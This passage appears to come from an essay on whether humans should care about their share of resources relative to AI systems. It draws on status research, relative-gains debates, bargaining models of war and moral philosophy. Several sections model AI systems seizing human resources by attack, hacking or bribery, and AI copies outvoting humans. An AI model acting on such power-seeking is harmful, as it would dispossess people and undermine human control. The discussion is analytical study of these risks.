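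Fairness strongly influenced the boys' choices, but they also favoured their own group, sometimes accepting fewer points for it to widen its lead. For example, choosing 11 points for their own group and 9 for the other, instead of 12 and 11, leaves their group one point worse off and the rivals two. Under the difference formula, where satisfaction is one's own amount minus γ times the other's, this choice gives more satisfaction only if γ is above one half. Tajfel and Turner's explanation is that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Lemyre considers this the most satisfactory explanation so far.

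The boys may also have acted out of self-interest. Each boy's pay depended on what the others awarded him, so he might have favoured his own group in the hope that its members would favour him in return. In 1993 a team that included the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi removed this motive by fixing participants' own pay in advance, and the favouritism disappeared.

The number of groups also seems to matter. *The minimal group paradigm*, a study that compared settings with two and three groups, found no discrimination when there were three, perhaps because people then think less in terms of "us" and "them". The paper describes this finding as preliminary and notes that real groups often discriminate against several others at once. Still, people might feel less rivalry with hundreds of AI systems that compete with each other than with AI as a single bloc.

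### Support for trade that helps foreigners

In an Eastern European folk tale, God offers a peasant called Vladimir anything he wants, but his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether Americans think about trade in a similar way.

In December 2013, Mutz and Kim had 2,350 people in a nationally representative survey read about a trade policy and rate it on a four-point scale. They randomly varied whether the policy created jobs in the United States and destroyed them in the partner country, did the reverse, or created jobs in both.

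Average support was 69% higher when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them. But as long as Americans gained, what happened abroad made no significant difference (average support was 2.78 in one condition and 2.74 in the other). If people felt the same way about humanity and AI, they would want humanity to gain and wouldn't care whether AI gained more.

These averages combine opposite preferences. People who scored above the median on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone prefers hierarchy between groups to equality, liked the policy better when foreigners lost jobs. People below the median preferred both countries to gain. The half of Americans who thought that trade creates jobs in one country at the expense of another also preferred the foreigners to lose. That could matter for AI, because land and galaxies are in fixed supply and people might easily see dividing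 resources as a contest.

It is less clear that the people who preferred a foreign loss wanted their country to be ahead. Respondents believed that Americans gained more when the trading partner lost jobs, although the policy created just as many American jobs either way. Some may therefore have supported the policy because they thought it was better for Americans. *The Politics of Trade*, a review of Mutz's later book, cites other researchers who interpret similar findings as a concern for fairness. It also reports that Canadians were less competitive about trade than Americans, so group rivalry may be stronger in some countries than in others.

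### The relative-gains debate

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about whether governments think like Vladimir. They call what one state gains compared with its rival relative gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the view of the realist school that fear of relative losses often prevents cooperation. No world government protects states from one another, so today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it richer if the deal would make its partner richer still. Grieco expressed this as

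U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the difference.

Suppose states A and B each have resources worth 100, and a trade deal would raise A to 120 and B to 180. A would gain 20, which is 60 less than B would gain, so U = 20 − 60k. A therefore refuses the deal if k is above one third, which corresponds to a γ above 0.25 in the difference formula. A state that cared only about its own resources would accept.

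Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that this problem is serious between two states but much less serious when there are more. If A is one of ten equal states and compares itself with the average of the other nine, B's gain of 80 raises that average by less than 9. A gains 20, so the deal moves A ahead of the average, and A accepts it however large k is.

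In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realists' argument instead of answering it. Snidal offered a further proof that his result does not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputes the result because he thinks it relies on two inaccurate assumptions. The example does need A to care about all nine states equally. If A fears only B, the other eight do not protect it from a rival with 180. The two-state case also applies to people who see AI as one dangerous bloc, however many friendly nations there are.

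### When gains can become force

Snidal and Grieco disagree about how much relative gains matter. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to show that a state's concern for relative gains can come from the constraints it faces rather than from a fixed preference. A state that wants only to be rich still has to worry about its partner's gains if the partner could use them to attack it.

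Suppose that after the deal between A and B, B could go to war with A, and the winner would take everything that survives. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its resources, as in the contest that favours the larger side (λ = 2). With 180 to A's 120, B would win 69% of the time.

| War destroys | B keeps in peace | B expects from war | A keeps in peace | A expects from war |
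|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything | 180 | 187 | 120 | 83 |
| 20% of everything | 180 | 166 | 120 | 74 |

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, B has nothing to gain by fighting, so its threats are not credible and A can safely take the deal. If war would destroy only a tenth, B can credibly threaten to attack unless A hands over some of its wealth. A expects to have 83 if it fights, so it would rather give in to any demand that leaves it with more than that, and it could end up with less than the 100 it had before the deal. A may therefore be right to refuse the deal even though it has no interest in rank.

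State A can lose out to state B even if they never fight. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than an agreement could have. Both states therefore have reason to settle, but B's extra strength lets it demand better terms.

A blog post by a political scientist, ** (2024), draws on Powell to argue that the whole debate confused causes with effects.

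The post attributes a state's concern for relative gains to its security situation, such as whether attacking is easier than defending. It adds that some goods can produce only relative gains. For example, when China and India reaffirmed the existing position on their disputed border in 1993, any territory China kept was territory India wanted.

Refusing a deal can also be ordinary haggling. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats bargaining over the terms of a deal as a separate problem. A may turn down a deal that gives it 120 and B 180 because it hopes for 150 each, which looks just like resentment of B's lead to an observer.

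### How large a share security requires

People with no interest in status have a reason to keep humanity's share large, but only while AI systems could use their holdings against humans. Even then, a larger share does not always make humans safer. In Powell (1996), the risk of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the division that fighting would probably produce. When the gap is small, the gains from fighting don't make up for the losses. A side that owns little may therefore be safer than one that owns much more than it can defend, because there is less to take.

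The next table applies this to humans and a single AI bloc, with the same rule for who wins as in the example of A and B. It assumes that the AI systems want only to increase their own resources.

| War destroys | AI systems gain by attacking if humans hold |
|---|---|
| 10% of everything | Between 11% and 44% |
| 20% of everything | No share makes attack worthwhile |
| Half as much as humans hold | Less than 33% |
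| As much as humans hold | No share makes attack worthwhile |

If war always destroys a tenth of all resources, humans are safer with 5% than with 30%. Raising their share would protect them only if it took them past 44%. However, a war against a very weak opponent would probably do less damage. If it destroys only half of what humans hold, they are in danger of attack with any share below a third, even 1%.

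Drexler maintains in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, so one party's wealth need not threaten another. He does not give the argument for this in the article and says the subject needs more investigation. The last row of the table shows one way it could be true. If a war would destroy as much as humans own, an attacker that won would have no more than it started with. To defend themselves, humans with 1% of resources would only need to make conquest worthless, perhaps by being able to wreck their own factories and power stations before anyone could seize them.

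North Korea is a real example of a weak party that is hard to attack. Its economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the American one, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul would make an invasion extremely destructive. China also has an interest in North Korea's survival, though, and humans might have no such patron, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. A weapon that lets a poor party defend itself also lets it make threats, as in Christiano's case of a 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world.

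Drexler's claim is most doubtful where an attacker can take property without damaging it. An AI system that broke into a bank's computers or bribed a legislature could acquire human property intact. The calculation also fails if the AI systems want something other than resources. They might attack because they feared that humans would build a rival AI, and making human property worthless would not deter them. So Drexler may be right about a world with strong defences against hacking and manipulation, but he has not shown that AI will lead to one.

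A fast change in relative power adds a separate danger, because the side in decline may prefer to fight while it still can. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't calm such fears by limiting its own future strength. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes. In his model, a shift in power never causes war if the two sides can bargain over the sources of power. Humans could seek a similar bargain with AI systems, letting them keep their wealth if they accepted limits on weapons and on access to critical infrastructure. If humans could verify it, such a bargain would give them security without a large share of resources, though it wouldn't satisfy people who want humanity to be ahead for its own sake.

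### Chips for Chinese companies

Security and the wish to stay ahead often lead to the same policy, so it is hard to tell which motive is behind it. On 19 November 2026, for example, the United States extended its controls on advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Those companies could not import the chips but had been able to rent computing power abroad.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

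The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives military reasons for its restrictions. It warns that advanced AI could help rivals develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It also says the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of these companies to train advanced models on American chips. A government would want that result whether it feared Chinese weapons or wanted American companies to stay in first place.

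Some details favour the security explanation. The licence requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, because the Bureau thinks they pose less of a threat. A government that minded every Chinese gain would have had no reason to make that exception. The United States had also relaxed its policy on direct sales in January. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes how officials began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they should refuse them. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that there was enough supply in the United States.

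Other details fit either motive. The November rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but largely exempts companies with American headquarters. Those companies may be more trustworthy, but the exemption also gives them an advantage. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), ends by describing the Bureau's mission, which includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". The United States could want that leadership for security, profit or pride.

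A chip that worked only for medical research would be a better test of a government's motives. A government concerned only with security would sell it to China freely, while one that wanted to lead in every field would hesitate. Likewise, someone who objects to AI systems owning a distant galaxy, even if they could never use it against humans, cares about more than safety.

### Humanity as a group

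Even strong group feeling would support preserving humanity's share only if people felt it for humanity. Mutz and Kim note that people can identify with many groups, including their nation and humanity. In the most lopsided version of their experiment, only 22% of respondents favoured a policy under which one American lost a job and 1,000 people in the partner country gained jobs.

One respondent explained that "humanity, not nationality, is what matters", but few others expressed that view. Mutz and Kim did not ask about machines, and someone who puts Americans before foreigners may well put foreigners before AI. Still, the result suggests that most people would accept a large loss to humanity as a whole for a small national gain.

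A common rival might weaken rivalries between nations. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from aliens. AI systems may not unite people in this way because, unlike aliens, they are built by companies and governments, and each may regard its own systems as allies against other countries. An American official, for example, might not see a powerful AI system in California and one in Beijing as members of the same group.

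Rivalry between nations could reduce humanity's share of resources. Suppose nations A and B each have resources worth 50, all under human control. Either nation can hand much of its economy and army to AI systems with their own aims. Doing so doubles the resources on its side to 100 but leaves its people in control of only 40.

| Who hands over control | Resources on A's side | Resources on B's side | Humanity's share |
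|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Only A | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 40% |

If each government wants as much power as possible relative to the other, each hands over control regardless of what the other does. They end up as evenly matched as they began, but their people control less and humanity's share has fallen to 40%. This is a positional arms race in which the nations give up human control in pursuit of rank. Fear of the other's army is enough to drive it, even if neither government cares about prestige.

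A government would make this trade only if it expected its AI systems to stay on its side. If it thought the systems had their own aims and might turn on it, it would see their 60 as a threat and would expect handing over control to weaken it. So the race is most dangerous when governments are too confident about alignment, or when they think losing to a rival nation would be worse than losing to AI systems.

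The two nations could agree to keep humans in control, and both peoples would be better off. But if A were ahead in AI, it would give up a larger advantage than B by signing. A might refuse for the reason Grieco gives, even though humanity's share would be higher with the agreement. B would be tempted to sign and then cheat, unless A could inspect its data centres. People who want their own nation to be ahead may therefore be among the main obstacles to preserving humanity's share of resources.

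## Whether preferences for status should count

People want some things that nobody should help them get. A jealous man may sincerely want his brother to fail an exam, but a good AI assistant would not help him by distracting the brother from studying. So even if people mind when machines outrank them, an aligned AI might have no reason to do anything about it. Whether it has one depends on which preferences it should help satisfy.

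### Two worlds

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the small world, humans hold all 10 units of resources. In the large world, humans and AI systems hold 500 units each. An AI that cared only about humanity's share would choose the small world, where humans hold 100% of resources rather than 50%, even though they would have only a fiftieth as much as in the large world.

Few people care enough about relative standing to prefer the small world. People in the large world have 50 times as much as people in the small one, and the average is 100 times higher if it includes AI systems. Under the ratio formula, people then prefer the large world if their γ is below 0.85. Every average estimate from the surveys is below that threshold, as is Luttmer's corrected estimate of 0.76 from happiness data. An AI could therefore give full weight to most people's preferences for relative standing and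 still choose the large world.

A third world is harder to judge. Suppose someone starts from the large world and destroys 490 of the AI systems' 500 units. Humans still hold 500 units, but their share rises to 98%. Anyone who minds AI wealth for its own sake would prefer this world, and their comfort, health and safety would stay the same. Their wish for standing therefore doesn't conflict with anything else they want for themselves, so an AI needs a view about whether that wish should count at all.

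### Reasons to leave status out

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who measured the good of society by how far people get what they prefer, argued for ignoring some preferences altogether. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he makes two corrections before adding preferences up. He first replaces what people actually want with what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He then removes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even those that remain after the first correction.

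He argues that utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards Ann can't give anyone a duty to help her hurt Ben out of spite. Ann's spiteful preferences therefore don't count, though she still belongs to the moral community.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) applies the same idea to AI. In his slides on how one robot should serve many humans, he proposes to "zero out" negative-altruism preferences, such as sadism and "pride/envy". If people's satisfaction follows the ratio formula, such an AI would set γ to zero for everyone and would count no benefit from destroying the 490 units.

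It is odd to group pride with sadism, though. A runner who trains harder to overtake a rival wants the same place on the podium as one who poisons the rival's drink. Harsanyi's argument about ill will clearly covers the poisoner, but less clearly covers the runner who trains. He admits in a note that he has no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate, and says that finding one would be a major step forward. Like the runner who trains, many people who want humanity to stay ahead of machines presumably bear their rivals no malice.

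The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a test that doesn't depend on motive. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that treating people as equals means counting only the personal ones. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the last dose of a medicine, and three neighbours who like Ann want her to have it. If every preference counts, Ann wins because her popularity makes her interest count four times and Ben's only once.

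The wish to have more than AI systems combines a personal preference to have more oneself with an external preference for them to have less. Dworkin's test counts only the personal preference, which again amounts to setting γ to zero. But the test also excludes generous preferences, because they too are about what others get. One example is the cosmopolitan willingness to let machines own much of the future, which Christiano described as a human preference. An AI that followed Dworkin would have to decide what machines deserve without considering people's resentment or goodwill toward them.

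Dworkin's argument also assumes that Ben has a right to equal consideration. If the AI systems holding the 500 units feel nothing and have no such right, counting human resentment of them wrongs nobody, unless the systems work for human owners, who would still be wronged.

In a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for counting the happiness or distress that people feel about how others are doing, but not preferences that don't affect how they feel. Someone would then have a claim if AI wealth made them miserable every day, but not if they merely thought worse of a world with rich machines.

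If low status matters only because it makes people miserable, an AI could relieve that misery without changing anyone's share of resources. AI systems might keep their wealth out of sight, for example, since income mattered more to happiness in Norway once people could look up one another's earnings. But that would hardly satisfy someone who wants to be ahead. Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want to actually have money, success, love, respect and social status, and would not settle for a perfect illusion of having them.

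### The levelling-down objection

Destroying the 490 units is a case of levelling down, since it improves humanity's relative position without giving anyone more. Philosophers usually raise levelling down as an objection to egalitarians, who think equality is good in itself. This view seems to imply that there is something good about taking a benefit from the rich even if the poor get none of it. Critics reply that a change can't be good in any way if it is good for nobody. Choosing the small world over the large one would be worse still, because humans themselves would lose 490 units.

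Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one of the things that matter. Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* compares a society where some people are at level 20 and others at level 10 with one where they are at 2,000 and 1,000. Many people think the richer society is better overall but worse in terms of equality, because the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000. Similarly, someone could regard humanity's lower share in the large world as a real loss and still choose that world without hesitation. On this view, share still matters but is no longer the only measure of success.

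Buchak (2023), in *Relative priority*, offers a view that never favours levelling down. She gives more weight to the good of those who are relatively worse off, but doesn't hold that being worse off than others is bad in itself. Suppose AI systems can be well or badly off, humans are the worse-off party, and a benefit to the worse-off party counts three times as much. Giving humans one unit of welfare then does more good than giving the AI systems two, but reducing the AI systems' welfare without benefiting humans still does only harm. On this view, the AI systems' wealth is a reason to help humans first, but not a reason to hold the AI systems back.

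However, the levelling-down objection can't show by itself that a wish for standing doesn't count. If people want standing, destroying the 490 units gives them something they want, so somebody does gain. A critic who replies that this gain is worthless needs Harsanyi's or Dworkin's argument to explain why.

### Reasons to count status

Harsanyi's own principle of preference autonomy gives one reason to count status. It holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. He excludes envy on the grounds that it has no claim on other people's help, which leaves open whether envious people gain when they get their way. An AI that ignored the wish for standing might therefore leave some people worse off by their own judgement. It would also be deciding which human wishes are respectable, and people might not trust it to exclude only envy.

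Self-respect is a stronger reason. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, who described self-respect as a secure sense that one's life and plans are worth something. Rawls thought that a person's position could be so far below others' that it wounds this sense, and that it would then be unreasonable to ask them to overcome their envy. So Rawls, unlike Harsanyi, would not dismiss all envy.

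Cass also cites Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in Smith's time a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would have taken it as a sign of disgraceful poverty. The standard for respectable dress can rise as a society gets richer. Cass imagines a society so wealthy that nobody takes you seriously unless you wear a cashmere shirt and crocodile leather shoes.

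Something similar could happen to a person ten thousand times richer than people are today. If everyone else negotiated through expensive AI agents, landlords and employers might ignore someone with a cheap one. But richer machines would raise the standard people have to meet only if people had to deal with those machines, or began to judge one another by what machines had. An AI system that owned a distant galaxy and never met anyone would not make a human's possessions seem inadequate.

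Wei Dai, who commented on Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, suggests a compromise based on a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each of a person's values or moral views has delegates. He thinks the drives for status should have some delegates, who should sometimes get their way when this doesn't hurt the other values much. Dai is describing how a person might decide, but an AI acting for people could follow the same rule.

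Suppose the AI could replace the large world with one where humans hold 499 units and AI systems hold 481. Humans would give up 0.2% of their resources and move from a tie to a narrow lead. The delegates for status would probably win a vote on this change if human comfort were the only consideration against it. They would lose votes on choosing the small world and on risking extinction for a larger share. Adding up weighted values instead, as in the formula with satiation, could justify an extinction risk of up to 17%.

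The AI systems would lose 19 units in this example, so the result also depends on whether any other delegates represent them. Dai adds a more exotic reason to tolerate competition for status. If some people are in a sense more real than others, perhaps because more simulations contain them, one person's gain in rank could outweigh another's equal loss. This would help in choosing between humans and AI systems only if there were a way to tell which were more real.

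### Wishes that other people oppose

Dai's rule resembles epsilon-magnanimity, but Bostrom and colleagues limit epsilon-magnanimity to values that face "no direct opposition", a condition that preferences for status do not easily meet. A plan to keep a dying language alive meets it because hardly anyone wants the language to die, even if others would like to spend the money elsewhere.

A wish to be ahead doesn't meet this condition if the rival also wants to be ahead, because the rival objects to the outcome itself, however few resources it takes. If AI systems don't care about rank, that direct opposition disappears, but the wish still requires a large share of resources. To hold more than a single AI bloc, humans need over half of everything, however large the economy is. A purely symbolic first place would require few resources. AI systems that didn't mind could leave humans every throne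 and presidency, though people might not value titles they kept only because the AI systems let them.

Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. In their example, a situation gives A and B each more reason to harm the other. The general advice would be for each to attack the other more, which neither would welcome. "Keep your own side ahead" has the same defect. If every person had an AI that followed it, the AIs would end up in a positional arms race and nobody's rank would improve.

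*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should not aim to satisfy preferences in the first place. It mentions antisocial preferences as one of the known difficulties with that aim. It proposes instead that each AI system be aligned with standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them.

People might agree on a rule that lets an AI assistant improve your grant application but not delete your rival's. Both actions would raise your rank, so the rule could separate fair competition from sabotage without a theory of which motives are legitimate. By the same rule, an AI could help humans earn more but not destroy the 490 units. But if only humans negotiate the rule, they might agree to keep machines poor.

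### When equality helps the worst off

The opera singer Maria Callas demanded that any opera house pay her one dollar more than its next-highest-paid singer. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, uses her as an example of a conflict with no solution that suits everyone, because another singer could reach the top only if Callas lost her place.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift think positional goods like this change the argument about levelling down. Suppose ten people apply for five jobs and employers hire those with the most schooling. An extra year of school for all ten doesn't change who gets hired. If the top five lose their private tutors, some of the others may get jobs without any more schooling. Levelling down education can therefore make the worst off better off in absolute terms.

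Egalitarians want equality for its own sake. Prioritarians care about how well off people are in absolute terms and give extra weight to the worst off, while sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Despite these differences, all three may have reason to favour a fairly equal distribution of positional goods, a view Cass calls the convergence thesis. It gives people who think envy should count for nothing a reason to care about relative position.

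Legal representation is one of Cass's examples of a positional good, and it shows how the thesis could apply to AI. Suppose you sue a company that AI systems own. You can afford a thousand hours of excellent legal work, far more than most people can today, but the company can afford a hundred thousand. Your lawyers are worth less to you because the company can hire more. You could want the company to have less money simply because you want a fair trial.

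Freiman doubts that levelling down usually helps. If it opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others they would have had, it leaves the people it was meant to help with fewer jobs. Brighouse and Swift also grant, in an abstract that appears in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), that an unequal distribution may leave some people worse off in one good but better off all things considered. Someone who loses a lawsuit to rich machines but lives to 150 thanks to the machines' medicine may still be better off overall.

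Cass points out another alternative, weakening the link between position and advantage. Employers could ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need. A society could also stop people from using wealth to buy political influence or far better healthcare and education. In the lawsuit, a court could limit both sides to a thousand hours. You would then have as good a chance as the company, whatever share of the world's resources its owners held. Limits like these would protect people from most of the harm from positional goods and sacrifice much less growth than preserving humanity's share would.

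### Standing as an equal

Some goods will always depend on position for their value. Cass distinguishes goods that are sensitive to position, such as education, from goods that consist in a position, such as first place in a race. Giving every runner a gold medal would not put them all in first place. He argues that the most important good of the second kind is a person's status as a citizen. Growth can't make up for low civic status, because being a second-class citizen means ranking below other citizens.

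In citizenship, unlike in a race, the position worth having is equality with others. Relational egalitarians, such as the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, think equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another. They object more to a society of superiors and inferiors than to unequal wealth. Their view gives a serious reason to care about standing as an equal, but it doesn't support trying to be ahead.

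In Cass's account, people have equal status only if they receive equal rights and other goods because their society regards them as equals, and everyone knows this. If a ruling group gave others the same goods out of pity, the others would still be inferiors. This is a real worry about the 1% outcome, because humans could live in luxury on an allowance from generous machines and still lack equal status if the allowance was a gift rather than a right.

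The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose republicanism Cass mentions as one way to spell out equal status, is similarly concerned with domination. In his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Humans would be unfree in the same way if AI systems could cancel their property or votes at will, even if they never did. Enforceable rights, independent courts and limits on what AI systems may control would address this directly.

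A majority share of resources is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal status. A citizen with a thousandth of the average wealth can have the same vote and the same rights in court as anyone else. If humans held 99% of all resources but a few families owned nearly all of that share, most people could still be second-class citizens. Cass allows that famous actors, and even bosses, can rank above others without threatening equal citizenship, as long as a boss's powers are limited and workers have other options. The same could be true of an AI employer.

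Humanity's share would still matter under relational equality. Cass expects relational equality to require limits on inequality in wealth, education and healthcare, because large gaps can create an elite with far better access to political and economic power. How strict the limits must be depends on what the advantage can buy and what people take it to mean. If AI systems with 99% of resources could fund every newspaper and political party, equal rights would soon give humans little protection. A ban on such spending might solve the problem, but if nobody could enforce it, a larger human share might be the only protection left.

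### If AI systems have interests too

The discussion so far applies even if the AI systems that own property feel nothing. But Bostrom and colleagues think sophisticated digital minds might have interests that matter morally, possibly including dignity, social belonging and political participation. If these systems have such interests, destroying the 490 units would hurt them, and humans' enjoyment of the result would be a weak justification.

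If AI systems also wanted status, counting everyone's wish for it could work against humans. Suppose 8 billion humans and 80 billion AI systems each want their own side to be ahead, equally strongly. An AI that added up these wishes impartially would put the AI systems first. People who think status should count therefore have to accept that result or explain why only humans' wish for status matters. If the AI ignored the wish on both sides, neither side would have a claim to be ahead.

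Developers might avoid the conflict by building AI systems that are content to rank below humans. Bostrom and colleagues think it may well be possible to design a human-level AI with no interest in avoiding what would count as enslavement for a human. But Cass notes that people can object to social exclusion even when its victims don't feel it. Someone who agrees might be uneasy about creating minds that are content to be inferior, much as they would be about raising a child to be a willing servant.

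Equal citizenship would raise a different problem, because software can copy itself. Suppose 8 billion humans share a democracy with 8 million AI systems, and everyone has one vote. Humans have 99.9% of the votes. If each AI system then makes a thousand copies of itself, humans become a minority, even though every individual is still an equal citizen.

Bostrom and colleagues see three ways for a democracy to respond, all of them unattractive:

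- **Deny some persons an equal vote.** One version lets a voter's copies divide the original vote between them, so an AI system that made 999 copies would leave each with a thousandth of a vote.
- **Restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.**
- **Let voting power go to whoever can pay for the most copies.** If humans had 1% of the wealth and spent the same fraction of it on new voters as AI systems did, they would get about 1% of the new votes.

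Under the last of these, humanity's share of political power would gradually come to match its share of resources. People who wanted only to remain equal citizens would then have a strong reason to preserve humanity's share of resources. Under the other two, they would have much less reason to do so.

### Whether the wish would survive reflection

An AI might serve what people would want after careful thought instead of what they want now. Harsanyi's work provides grounds for arguing either that people would still want to be ahead of others after such thought or that they would not.

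He describes how people pick up drives that no longer serve them. Something useful as a means can become an end, and he gives status seeking and money making as examples. These can displace more valuable activities, which the person would not want if fully informed. His long list of basic human desires includes security, friendship and worthwhile accomplishment but not status, although the same paper includes status among the things people actually want.

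Drives also spread to situations that only resemble the original one. Harsanyi gives the example of resenting a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher. The wish to outrank machines could have a similar origin. Among humans, higher-ranked people often get better jobs and better treatment, so it makes sense to mind falling behind. If a rich AI system takes nothing from you and nobody thinks less of you because of it, your discomfort may be a habit you learned from competing with other people, and you might stop minding once you understood this.

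People can't learn what to value from information alone. Harsanyi imagines Peter, a gifted young man who chooses to become a historian rather than a mathematician. An observer can say that Peter has misjudged his talent or his job prospects, but can't call his choice wrong on the ground that mathematics is nobler if Peter doesn't want to choose on that basis. Similarly, someone who knows that AI systems are harmless and still wants humanity to come first has made no factual mistake. Lee Sedol, for example, knew as well as anyone how strong the Go-playing machine was, and he retired because nobody could defeat it.

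Harsanyi suggests two ways to find out what a person would want with better information, which are to analyse their current preferences and to look at the preferences of people who know more. Hardly anyone yet has that better information about AI wealth. Most professional chess and Go players kept competing after machines overtook them, which suggests that many people would accept ranking below AIs. But those players could still win titles against other humans, and they lost no political power.

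A test of the first kind is available now. When a smoker decides to quit, keeps smoking, and seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes the request for help as evidence that the smoker's real preference is to stop. Researchers could similarly ask people who resent rich machines whether they would take a harmless pill that ended the resentment. Those who would take it want relief more than a larger share for humanity. Anyone who would refuse may have a preference that survives reflection, though Harsanyi would still exclude that preference if it is simply envy.
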